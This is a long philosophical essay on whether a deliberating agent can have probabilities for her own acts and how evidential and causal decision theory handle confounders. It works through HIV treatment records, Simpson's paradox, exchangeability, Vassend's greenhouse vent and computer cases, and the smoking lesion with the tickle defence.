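*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out James Joyce's argument for giving act probabilities a larger role. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning and that act probabilities don't help justify a choice, but he thinks they are needed to explain how a person brings about her own acts. To regard A as under her control, she must believe that deciding on A will lead to A. As she comes to see A as the better option, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and once she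 is certain, she has decided.

This looks like wishful thinking, since she becomes certain without learning anything from outside. Joyce replies that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident is itself evidence for the greater confidence. He concludes that a deliberating person may ignore her earlier evidence about what she would do.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce speaks of a belief about a decision where Frank Ramsey would have spoken of an intention, and both sides can accept that it has a degree and a content. For someone building a joint distribution, the choice of word matters less than whether the number can be combined with other evidence. A doctor who has a credence of 0.6 that a patient will take his pills can use it to estimate the patient's health next month. If 0.6 only measures how far the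 student has got in making up her mind, it is much less clear what she may infer from it.

A 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, explains control as probability tracking desirability. On this approach, the opening bet is informative after all. The offer made B both more desirable and more likely, as one would expect if B is under the decider's control. A bet that paid her for rain would make rain more desirable but no more likely. Act probabilities would then help identify which propositions are acts, which Jeffrey's framework leaves open. This answers Spohn better than the point about saving time does, but it requires only that the probabilities exist and can change. EDT still doesn't use them to rank the acts.

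### Gaps in the decider's credences

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the thesis is false and that accepting it would damage much of probability theory. If people cannot have credences about what they are deliberating about, gaps appear in their credences every time they make a decision. In one example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can have no credence that his wife will worry. He also objects that his credences would vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, without evidence to explain either change. And it seems odd that onlookers may predict his choice while he may not, since he usually knows more about it than they do.

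Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps like these are common. In their example, a detective was 75% confident that the butler was guilty until she found new evidence at lunch. She is now walking in the garden, working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that her credence is still 0.75, but she doesn't have a new one yet. If deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, it leaves the same kind of gap.

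Liu and Price also offer a deeper explanation, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Moran and others call this transparency. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks him at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. He can answer the second question only by answering the first.

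The detective example is a good answer to the complaint that gaps are bizarre, but it is less help to EDT, because EDT needs its probabilities while the decision is still open. Transparency explains how people usually arrive at a view about what they will do, but it doesn't show that a forecast is impossible. Rabinowicz quotes a remark by Howard Sobel that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we often find that we already have an opinion. Liu and Price allow for this in a way, since they accept that the thesis fails on a broad enough use of "credence" or "agent". For example, a guest with a phone that predicts his breakfasts could count as an agent with act probabilities if the phone were included as part of the agent.

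Vavova takes a middle position in *Deliberation and prediction*. She thinks deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't prevent it. Following Berislav Marušić, she imagines someone who wants to run a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. A second runner is certain to train, but the organisers assign places by lottery and she has only a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30% as though it came from a lottery, because it is up to her whether she trains. She should still take the figure into account, because it is evidence that the training will be hard and that she may need help.

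Vavova leaves open how to express this in probabilities. She suggests that the first runner might have a higher credence in success than 0.3, or might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The example bears less directly on Levi and Spohn than it seems, because months of training involve many later choices, and Levi allows people to predict those. The example still suggests that the student should be careful with any figure for how often people like her study, even if she is entitled to use it.

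### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, defends the thesis by describing a choice with the same structure as a logical paradox. The sentence "this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. In Gaifman's example, Adam may take one box containing $10 or two such boxes, and a completely trustworthy man promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box would normally be irrational, but if it earns him $100 it is rational, so he doesn't get the bonus. The same happens if he takes both boxes in the hope of the bonus. Gaifman concludes that Adam has to ignore the promise when deliberating and take both boxes for the $20.

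He generalises this into a principle of acyclicity. A person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the options, but not to her own choosing, unless she wants her choice to show something to someone else. An estimate of how likely she is to choose A refers to her choosing, so she may not use it as a reason.

In a second case, a friend asks Eve for a loan. She values repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7 and no repayment at −16, and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lending is therefore worth 8.9, and not lending is worth 0. Then Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people, puts the probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and adds that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve gives Cassandra's figures a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2, lending is worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong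 about what Eve would do, which would lower Cassandra's weight, say to 0.7. Lending would then be worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she does, Cassandra's record improves and her weight rises again, which means Eve should have refused.

Gaifman breaks the cycle by forbidding Eve to use her own choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability while she is choosing. In general, he requires a person's prior probabilities to make her choice independent of every event on which she thinks it has no bearing. If Y is such an event, P(Y | A) must equal P(Y).

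This requirement affects EDT more than the ban on act probabilities does. Gaifman accepts that act probabilities are usually harmless, but a correlation between the act and an earlier fact does affect the decision. The student who may have a flair for her subject had a credence of 0.5 that she has it, and 0.75 given that she studies. If she judges that studying has no bearing on whether she has it, Gaifman's requirement reduces the 0.75 to 0.5. Her probability of passing is then 0.8 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. CDT used these same figures, so both theories now recommend that she not study.

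If "no bearing" means that the act has no effect on the event, the requirement builds CDT's answer into the prior, and an evidentialist would ask why the student must ignore a correlation she has good reason to believe in. If it means that the act is no evidence about the event, the requirement is true but trivial. Gaifman says that causal considerations usually settle whether an act has a bearing on an event, but may not be enough in extreme cases.

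He does discuss people who predict their own decisions. He suggests that someone who estimates how likely she is to accept a job offer has in effect handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits she knows. That seems a fair description of how many students decide whether to study. But if it is right, such a student can have probabilities for her own acts after all, because she is observing the decision as well as making it.

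### EDT without act probabilities

EDT doesn't need act probabilities if conditional probabilities are primitive rather than derived from other probabilities. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Liu and Price list Alfréd Rényi, D. H. Mellor and Hájek among the later defenders of this approach. Hájek doesn't need it to account for deliberation, because he thinks that people can predict their own choices.

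On this approach, the basic object is a function P( · | · ) with two places. For each condition A that the function allows, P( · | A) obeys the ordinary rules of probability and P(A | A) = 1. The different conditions are connected by a product rule:

P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the decider has a positive probability for A, the usual ratio formula for P(O | A) follows as a special case. P(O | A) can also have a value when she has no probability for A, or when that probability is zero, as it may be for a computer program that can prove what it will do.

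The student needs only her 0.9 and 0.2 to choose. Rabinowicz proposes that such an incomplete set of probabilities is acceptable if someone could in principle extend it to a complete and consistent one. The student's set passes this test because the credence that she will study could be any number between 0 and 1. Levi also accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. He rejects Jeffrey's original theory, in which every proposition has a probability, and he rejects CDT insofar as it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory.

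However, the student no longer has a joint distribution, only a separate distribution over results for each act. She cannot say that the chance that she studies and passes is 0.54, and if her parents ask how likely she is to pass, she can only say that it depends on whether she studies. Without the ratio definition, she also loses the usual way of calculating conditional probabilities from whatever she knows. She has to judge each one directly or derive it from other probabilities that are conditional on the same act.

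The most serious loss for EDT concerns the causes of her act. In the full model, she had a credence of 0.5 that she has a flair for the subject, and her probability of studying was 0.9 if she had it and 0.3 if she didn't. From these she could calculate P(study) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and P(flair | study) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. Under the strong thesis, she can have the 0.9 and 0.3, since they are conditional, but she can't also have the 0.5, because the three together determine P(study).

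She could instead take P(flair | study) = 0.75 and P(flair | don't study) = 0.125 as primitive. But if she also kept her credence of 0.5 that she has the flair, the formula for P(A) given earlier would again give her a probability of (0.5 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.6 for studying. So to avoid having a probability for studying while she decides whether to study tonight, she must have no definite credence about whether she has a talent that she either has or lacks already. She can keep that credence if she makes flair independent of studying, as Gaifman's requirement would have her do if she judged that studying had no bearing on flair. But then studying is no longer evidence of flair, and EDT agrees with CDT. Levi similarly holds that the well-known problems in which EDT and CDT disagree are not proper decision problems, because their probabilities imply probabilities for the decider's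 own acts.

This is a lot to give up to avoid act probabilities, and the arguments from betting do not seem strong enough to justify it. A decider who does give it up may still be able to get 0.75 and 0.125 from data about other people. Nobody objects to a joint distribution over the talents and study habits of last year's students, and it might show that 75% of those who studied had a flair for the subject, compared with 12.5% of those who didn't. She could use these figures without assigning any probability to her own studying, but she would need a reason to think that her studying is related to her talent in the same way as theirs was.

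## HIV treatment records: from population figures to a probability for one's own act

A doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug can look up what happened to earlier patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 people with HIV, half of them severely ill. Its doctors treated most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones. The figures below are invented:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
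|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mild, treated | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Treated patients died less often in both groups but more often overall. Of the 500 treated patients, 185 (37%) died, compared with 120 (24%) of the 500 untreated patients. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because severity is a confounder. Of the treated patients, 90% were severely ill, compared with 10% of the untreated.

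The usual correction is to adjust for severity, weighting each group's death rate by its share of all patients. This gives a death rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25% with treatment and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% without it.

A new patient arrives from the same population, and the doctor has no information about how ill he is. If she uses 0.37 as her probability of death given treatment and 0.24 given no treatment, EDT implies that she should withhold a drug that would probably help him. Some critics think this is what EDT recommends.

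### Two treatments and an unrecorded health factor

Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, pressed this criticism in the 2013 forum debate about HIV records. His example is harder than the one in the table above. Patients can receive HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, on two occasions. The first treatment, A0, is assigned at random. Doctors then measure the patients' vital signs, L0, and use a known policy based on those signs to decide who gets the second treatment, A1. An unrecorded health factor affects both the vital signs and the risk of death. Shpitser allowed his opponents unlimited records and the causal graph, and asked how EDT would decide whether to give the drugs.

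His own answer was to calculate the death rate for each pair of treatments as

sum over L0 of E[death | A1, L0, A0] × p(L0 | A0)

E[death | A1, L0, A0] is the death rate among patients with that combination of treatments and vital signs, and p(L0 | A0) is the share of patients with the same first treatment, or lack of it, who then had those vital signs. Statisticians call the expression that combines these two terms the g-formula.

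An invented example shows why he chose it. Half the patients have poor underlying health. Of these, 70% die if they are never treated and 50% if they are treated twice. The other half have a 10% risk of death either way. Treating everyone twice would therefore lower the death rate from 40% to 30%. The doctors can't see underlying health, but their records contain these figures:

| | Poor vital signs | Good vital signs |
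|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, with first treatment | 20% | 80% |
| Death rate if treated twice | 46% | 26% |
| Share of patients, without first treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Death rate if never treated | 58% | 22% |

Among patients with good vital signs, those treated twice die more often than those never treated, though the drugs harm nobody. The first treatment improves the vital signs of many people whose underlying health is poor, so good vital signs are weaker evidence of good health in someone who has been treated.

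Suppose the policy was to give the second treatment to 80% of the patients with poor vital signs and 20% of those with good ones. The raw death rates are then 36% for patients treated twice and 29.2% for those never treated, so the drugs look harmful. Ordinary adjustment weights by the share of patients with poor vital signs in the whole sample, which is 35%. This gives 33% and 34.6%, which misses most of the benefit. Shpitser's formula instead uses the share within each first-treatment group, which is 20% for patients who were treated and 50% for those who weren't. It gives the correct death rates of 0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 26% = 30% with both treatments and 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 22% = 40% with neither.

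### Other patients' treatment and this doctor's act

Defenders of EDT replied that the records describe other doctors' treatment of other patients, while EDT needs a probability for this doctor's treatment of this patient. *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, an online essay that grew out of the debate, develops this reply by treating each patient's outcome as a separate variable that takes a single value. Nobody has observed the outcome of the act the doctor is considering, so she has to estimate it, and earlier outcomes help only if she thinks the cases are alike. Another participant pointed out that nobody would expect EDT to count records about hamsters, even if they made up half the data.

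In the first example, the doctor's probability that the new patient will die if she treats him is

P(death | I treat) = P(severe | I treat) × 0.4 + P(mild | I treat) × 0.1

In the records, 90% of treated patients were severely ill, because doctors could see how ill patients were when deciding whom to treat. This doctor can't see how ill her patient is. If her choice doesn't depend on severity in any way, her treating him is no evidence about it, and P(severe | I treat) is 0.5. Her probability that he dies is then 0.25 if she treats him and, by the same reasoning, 0.40 if she doesn't. These are the same as the adjusted figures, but she reached them by conditioning on her own act.

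The same step leads to Shpitser's formula. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(death | A0) = sum over L0 and A1 of P(L0 | A0) × P(A1 | L0, A0) × P(death | A0, L0, A1)

The middle factor describes how a doctor decides on the second treatment. It was 0.8 or 0.2 for the doctors in the records, but for a doctor who has resolved to treat twice whatever happens, it is 1 for treating and 0 for not treating. If she uses her own values for this factor and keeps the other two factors from the records, she gets the g-formula. She may keep the last factor because the old policy used only the vital signs and the first treatment, so among patients who match on both, the second treatment gave no further information about their underlying health.

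All this depends on the doctor being right about herself. Suppose that in the first example she reacts to the patient's appearance without noticing, so that 70% of the patients she treats are severely ill, and 30% of those she doesn't treat. Her figures become 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 with treatment and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32 without. If her unnoticed reactions were accurate enough to make the shares 90% and 10%, as in the records, her figures would again be 0.37 and 0.24, and EDT would favour not treating. If she noticed her hunch, she could use it as evidence of severity, and treating would look better whatever the hunch was. This is the idea behind the "tickle defence" of EDT.

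### Causal knowledge by the back door

Shpitser did not accept the reply. He held that EDT may use only quantities calculated from the joint distribution of the observed variables. A doctor who chooses her probabilities by thinking about confounders is, in his view, using CDT and calling it EDT.

He supported this by pointing out that different causal graphs can fit the same distribution. The HIV table can illustrate this. Suppose its numbers stayed the same, but "severe" and "mild" were replaced with high and low levels of a toxin in the blood a month after the treatment decision, and the doctors had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin. Then 90% of treated patients would have a high toxin level because the drug causes it. The raw rates of 37% and 24% would show the drug's real effect, and the doctor should withhold the drug. No one could tell this case from the original one by the numbers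 alone.

Shpitser is right that the records alone don't settle what the doctor should do, but the doctor can base her credences on more than the records. She knows that severity came before the choice of treatment and that the toxin came after it. So she sets P(severe | I treat) at 0.5 in the severity case and P(high toxin | I treat) at 0.9 in the toxin case. Her joint distribution, which includes her own act, therefore differs between the two cases even though the table is the same. She used causal knowledge to arrive at it, and it is hard to see how she could have done so otherwise.

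EDT and CDT still disagree about the doctor with accurate but unnoticed reactions. CDT gives her 25% and 40%, while EDT gives her 37% and 24%. CDT's advice is better in this case, so the example doesn't count in EDT's favor, but it shows that an evidentialist can use causal knowledge without adopting the causalist's rule.

CDT also depends on an assumption about the doctor. In the discussion of *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, Shpitser says he thinks CDT is the right theory under certain conditions, one of which is that the decider's action breaks the links between a variable and its usual causes. Here the link runs from severity to treatment. The evidentialist doctor makes an assumption about the same link when she sets P(severe | I treat) equal to P(severe).

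Another commenter on the essay describes a robot that prefers there to be no fire and can switch off a fire alarm. If the robot's model contains only "fire" and "alarm", and it conditions on the alarm being silent, it will switch the alarm off, because fires are rarer when the alarm is silent. Adding a variable for whether someone has pressed the switch would solve the problem, because silence after pressing the switch is no evidence about fire. The commenter still prefers a causal graph, partly because one graph covers many possible interventions, and partly because a programmer can't rely on a robot to have human intuition about which correlations still apply. This is a good practical argument for CDT, but it concerns how easily people can build the right model and leaves open which rule to apply once they have it.

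### Reference classes and unique acts

The doctor's patient belongs to many groups with different death rates, such as people with HIV, treated patients, and treated patients under forty. To get a probability from a frequency, the doctor has to choose one of these groups as her reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This doesn't help her much, because the class that misled her, "treated patients", is already narrower than "patients".

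Under EDT, the reference class has to match the doctor as well as the patient. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, another online essay, distinguishes how accurately a study describes its subjects from how well those subjects represent people who know about the study when they act. The hospital's records may be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to what this doctor's act indicates, because the doctors who produced them knew how ill their patients were.

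If she keeps narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only the present case. One critic of EDT has objected that people's acts are often unique, so there is no obvious joint distribution over acts and outcomes. But the doctor can assemble the probability from parts, even though nobody has made this decision about this patient before. She can estimate how common severe illness is from the hospital's admissions, and use the treatment records to estimate how often severe and mild cases die with the drug and without it. The only part with no track record is P(severe | I treat), which she has to judge from what she knows about how she is choosing. This is easy if she knows that she has no information about the patient's condition, but harder if she doesn't know what is influencing her.

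### Exchangeability

Statisticians make the idea that cases are alike more exact with the concept of exchangeability. A person regards a set of patients as exchangeable if reordering them makes no difference to her probabilities. For example, she thinks it just as likely that the third patient dies and the eighth survives as the other way round. Bruno de Finetti proved that if she would regard any number of such patients as exchangeable, her probabilities must be the same as if each patient independently faced the same unknown risk of death. As the records accumulate, her credence that the next patient will die then approaches the observed death rate, unless she had ruled that rate out from the start.

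Whether she regards the patients as exchangeable depends on what she knows about them. If she learned which ones were severely ill, she would no longer regard them all as exchangeable. This fits Lindley's view in *The philosophy of statistics* (2000) that probabilities are personal and that statistical inference depends on constructing a probability model.

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as passing from a population to a new individual, and use exchangeability to make the connection. Their best-known example concerns 80 patients:

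| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Women | 2 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| All | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

Treated patients recovered more often overall but less often within each sex, and Lindley and Novick advise against the treatment. They then use the same numbers for plants, replacing the two treatments with two varieties, recovery with a high yield, and sex with height. Now they recommend the variety that does better overall. A new patient is exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. A farmer about to sow doesn't know how tall a plant will grow, and she can regard it as exchangeable with all earlier plants of its variety.

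Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, criticises this treatment in his book *Causality* (2000). The two tables are identical, so something other than the numbers must explain the different advice. Pearl thinks the explanation is our causal knowledge that a treatment can't change a patient's sex, but a plant's variety can affect its height. Lindley and Novick had declined to discuss causation because they thought it was not well defined. Pearl thinks that people judge exchangeability by thinking about causes, and that drawing the graph is clearer.

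This seems right about where such judgments come from, but a graph can't replace them entirely. The HIV doctor could know the correct graph for the recorded patients and still have to decide whether her patient, and her way of choosing, are like those in the records.

### Intention to treat as a separate variable

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, tries to bring the two approaches together. He describes causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which someone uses data about other people to make her own choice. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, regards the framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs, although Dawid gives the arrows no causal meaning beyond the independence claims they represent.

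In Dawid's main example, he has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. His choice has no probability, as Spohn and Levi would also say. He needs only two distributions for how long the headache will last, one for each act. He can estimate them from people with similar headaches, provided that he would be exchangeable with those who took aspirin if he took it, and with those who didn't if he didn't. He could also use his own past headaches, which might give different figures. Dawid concludes that there is no "objective" distribution for him to discover, since any distribution he reaches depends partly on which cases he compares with his own.

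When other people decide who gets treated, Dawid uses two variables. The intention to treat, T*, is the treatment for which someone selected a patient. The other variable is the treatment that the patient actually receives. In the data they always coincide, but one can ask what would happen if they came apart. If the doctors in the HIV table relied on nothing relevant except severity, the death rates would be:

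| | If treated | If not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for treatment | 37% | 56% |
| Not selected | 13% | 24% |
| All patients | 25% | 40% |

Only the 37% and the 24% come directly from the records. The 56%, for instance, is calculated by applying the death rates without treatment to the patients selected for treatment. Since 90% of them were severely ill, the calculation is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%. The table shows that treatment would help both groups. The raw comparison is misleading because the treated group was sicker than the untreated group.

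Dawid calls selection "ignorable" if, once the treatment is fixed, a patient's outcome doesn't depend on whether someone selected him for it. The first two rows would then be the same. Nobody can test this with the records, since no patient in them was selected for treatment and then went without. The best reason to believe it is that a randomising device made the selection. Where selection isn't ignorable overall, it may still be ignorable within groups that share some earlier characteristic, as it is here within each level of severity.

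The distinction helps to explain what EDT requires of the doctor. In Dawid's account, her own T* need not exist. She simply applies a treatment, so she uses the bottom row. An evidentialist has to ask what her act would indicate about the patient:

- If her choice is unrelated to severity, she also uses the bottom row.
- If she chooses as the doctors in the records did, without being aware of her reasons, her act indicates which group the patient belongs to. She compares 37% with 24%.
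- If she finds that she is inclined to treat, and her inclinations are as informative as those doctors' selections were, she compares 37% with 56%.

CDT would recommend treatment in all three situations, and EDT recommends it in the first and last.

Dawid wants to remove the intention variables once he has used them to justify the rest of the model. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that without them his approach can't express the effect of treatment on the people who received it, which here is the difference between 37% and 56%. An evidentialist has a further reason to keep them, because they are the part of the model that describes the decider.

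### When it is best to leave things alone

Vassend argues that holding the confounder fixed, which has given EDT the right answer in every case so far, is not always enough. In his cases, the best act is to leave a system alone. For example, someone without technical skills owns a computer that occasionally freezes and is wondering whether to try to repair it. Even if she doesn't have exact probabilities, she can reason that leaving the computer alone won't change the chance that it works, and that interfering will lower it.

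A greenhouse vent has the structure of Vassend's formal example. Suppose warm and cold days are equally common, and the vent adjusts itself correctly 90% of the time. If the owner fixes it open or shut without knowing the weather, the vent will be right only 50% of the time. She thinks she has a 10% chance of fixing it open, a 10% chance of fixing it shut, and an 80% chance of leaving it alone. Her overall credence that the vent will be right is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Supposing that she leaves it alone raises this to 0.9, so on EDT the first claim is false.

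Vassend proves that this holds in general. The overall credence is an average of the credences conditional on each act, so it can't equal the highest of them while the others are lower, unless one act has probability 1. Holding a confounder fixed makes no difference, because the same is true within each of its values. He doesn't assume that the owner has probabilities for her acts, only that some set of act probabilities would fit her other credences. Probability 1 for leaving the vent alone would fit both claims, so to get a contradiction he also has to assume that she isn't committed to being certain she'll leave it alone. Most people in the debate about act probabilities would accept that assumption.

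EDT still gives the right advice here, since leaving the vent alone has the highest conditional probability of success. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can say this, but thinks it has a drawback. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, a credence of 2/3 that it will work next week is natural. A causalist can adopt this figure before thinking about what she will do, but an evidentialist can't if she thinks she might interfere.

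It isn't clear that this is a drawback. The figure of 2/3 comes from weeks in which nobody tampered with the computer. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that she will tamper with it, and that tampering would reduce its chance of working to 1/3, her credence that it will work should be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. She can use the past frequency as the probability that the computer will work if she leaves it alone, but using it as her overall credence would be a mistake about reference classes, much like using 37% for the HIV patient.

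She can also keep the reasoning Vassend wants to preserve by comparing each act with the past frequency instead of with her overall credence. She expects the computer to work as often as before if she leaves it alone, and less often if she interferes. Vassend considers a similar proposal, in which the evidentialist has one distribution for the undisturbed system and another that includes her acts. He objects that she has no evidential reason to keep the first. But a record of past weeks is evidence, and she can use it without adopting a second set of credences.

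She does need a reason to think that a week in which she decides to leave the computer alone will be like the weeks in the record. Holding confounders fixed would not give her one, so Vassend is right that EDT takes more than conditioning on confounders. Her reason is probably causal, since she believes that going to the cinema instead of opening the case does not affect the machine.

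## The smoking lesion: putting the decider's desires into the model

In the smoking lesion problem, the confounder is a fact about the decider instead of a patient, as it was in the HIV records, and it affects her act by changing what she wants. The problem goes back to a real dispute about whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene might dispose some smokers both to smoke and to develop the disease, so that smoking would be a sign of cancer and not a cause. He was wrong about smoking, but philosophers kept the idea as an imaginary case, usually with a lesion in place of the gene.

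Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Cancer follows in 80% of people with it and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. A strong desire to smoke occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it. Everyone who has the strong desire smokes, and nobody else does. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | People | Get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, strong desire, smoke | 180 | 144 |
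| Lesion, no strong desire, don't smoke | 20 | 16 |
| No lesion, strong desire, smoke | 160 | 16 |
| No lesion, no strong desire, don't smoke | 640 | 64 |

Of the 340 smokers, 160 get cancer (47%), compared with 80 of the 660 non-smokers (12%). Suppose a decider likes smoking, which is worth 10 to her, and cancer is worth −100. If she uses these percentages as her conditional probabilities, smoking is worth 10 − 47 = −37 and abstaining is worth −12, so EDT recommends that she abstain. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 10 and does not change her chance of cancer. Most writers on the problem side with CDT. David Lewis thought that EDT's policy in such cases was irrational and amounted to managing the news.

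### The tickle defence

The two percentages leave out what the decider may know about her own desires. If she knows that she has the strong desire, she belongs with the 340 people in the table who have it, and her chance of cancer is 47% before she acts. Provided that her act gives her no further information about the lesion, her chance stays at 47% whether she smokes or abstains. Smoking is then worth −37 and abstaining −47, so smoking is the better choice under EDT, as it is under CDT.

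Philosophers call this the tickle defence because she can feel the desire before she acts, like a tickle. If she knows whether she has the desire, and the lesion influences smoking only through it, then the desire screens off smoking from the lesion.

Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), tried to show that such conditions always hold for a rational decider, so that EDT and CDT never really conflict. His main assumption, quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), is that a common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best when she evaluates her options, and that she believes this. Eells could therefore use a proposition about all her relevant beliefs and desires as the screening factor, without needing a special craving. He called this proposition a metatickle.

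### How well the decider must know her desires

Suppose the decider knows that she likes smoking but is only 99% sure that her liking counts as the strong desire. She also believes that all and only people with the strong desire smoke. If she abstained, she would have to conclude that she lacked the desire. Her probability of cancer given abstaining is therefore 12%, the same as before she introspected, and EDT again recommends abstaining. Any doubt, however small, has this effect.

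The result is less abrupt if smoking is an imperfect sign of the desire. Suppose that 90% of people with the strong desire smoke and 10% of people without it do, and that the lesion has no other influence on who smokes. Her probabilities then depend on how sure she is:

| Credence that she has the strong desire | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she abstains | EDT recommends |
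|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (the share of the population) | 41% | 14% | Abstaining |
| 90% | 47% | 30% | Abstaining |
| 99% | 47% | 44% | Smoking |

The recommendation changes when she is about 96% sure. If smoking were worth 20 to her instead of 10, being 90% sure would be enough. So the tickle defence still works if she has some doubt, but how much doubt she can have depends on the stakes and on how closely people's acts follow their desires.

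Lewis had this situation in mind when he objected to the defence. As Huttegger quotes him, Lewis granted that the problem cannot arise for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including someone who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts".

Huttegger replies that CDT also demands a lot of a decider, who has to form credences about all the relevant causal relationships. He also thinks that we compare the two theories to find out which is the better guide in its best version, and that EDT can guide a decider only if she has access to the utilities and credences that go into it. He borrows a point from Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how people could act on beliefs they have no introspective access to. This access need not be conscious,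 because people can have unconscious beliefs about their own beliefs.

The reply works if the aim is to compare ideals. It is less convincing for the decider in the table, who can supply every number that EDT needs. She knows that smoking is worth 10 to her, but not whether a liking of that strength is the kind that the lesion produces. In this example, CDT also requires her to know less than Huttegger's comparison suggests. She needs to know that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but she can be wrong about everything else, including her chance of having the lesion, without changing CDT's recommendation.

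### When the lesion affects more than her desires

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, grants for the sake of argument that a decider knows her beliefs and desires, but objects to the defence because people sometimes choose one thing and do another. If the lesion influences these slips, knowing her desires will not screen off her act from the lesion.

Suppose the 340 people with the strong desire now deliberate. Half of those with the lesion and half of those without it choose to smoke, and the rest choose to abstain. Of the 90 people with the lesion who choose to abstain, 45 give in and smoke anyway, while everyone else does what they chose. There are now 215 smokers, of whom 116 get cancer (54%), and 125 people who abstain, of whom 44 get cancer (35%). A decider who knows that she has the strong desire, and who thinks of herself as one of these people, values smoking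 at −44 and abstaining at −35. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, although smoking still has no effect on cancer.

To rule this out, a defender of EDT needs what Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Among people with the lesion, slips from abstaining into smoking must be as common as slips the other way, and the same must hold among people without it. Eells and Elliott Sober defended a condition of this kind in 1986. They argued that if a decider thinks something will push her act into line with the lesion however she deliberates, the standards of rational choice don't properly apply to her problem. The further she is from symmetry, the less appropriate those standards are, so EDT's failures there matter less.

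Armendt answers that only extreme asymmetry makes deliberation pointless. In the example, half of the people with the lesion who choose to abstain succeed, and everyone else does what they choose. It would be strange to say they have nothing to decide. Armendt adds that even if the appropriateness of applying a theory of rational choice is a matter of degree, EDT goes wrong in problems where applying one is appropriate to some degree.

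An evidentialist could also respond by evaluating the choice instead of the act. In this example, choosing to smoke isn't evidence of the lesion, so the chance of cancer is 47% whatever she chooses, and choosing to smoke has the higher expected utility. This response seems natural because she controls her choice, but it fails if the lesion can influence the choice itself. Armendt describes a similar case, in which a decider believes that in a random 1% of her problems, space aliens influence the intention she forms in a way she cannot detect. Even in the other 99%, she therefore doesn't know that her choice comes only from her beliefs and desires, and Armendt thinks it would be absurd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to her.

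He is right that she violates Eells's assumption, but a small violation need not change what EDT recommends. If something pushed 1% of the people with the lesion towards choosing to smoke, the two probabilities of cancer would differ by about a third of a percentage point. With cancer at −100, that difference would lower the expected utility of smoking, relative to not smoking, by about 0.35, which is much less than the 10 that smoking adds.

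Jeffrey discusses a version whose model contains the gene and the act but no separate variable for the smoker's desires. In *Decision*, a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis has a credence of 0.3 that she carries the bad form of the gene. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For other smokers, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Her chance of cancer is therefore 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she found out which form she had, her chance would be either 20% or 1%, whether or not she continued, and she would prefer to continue.

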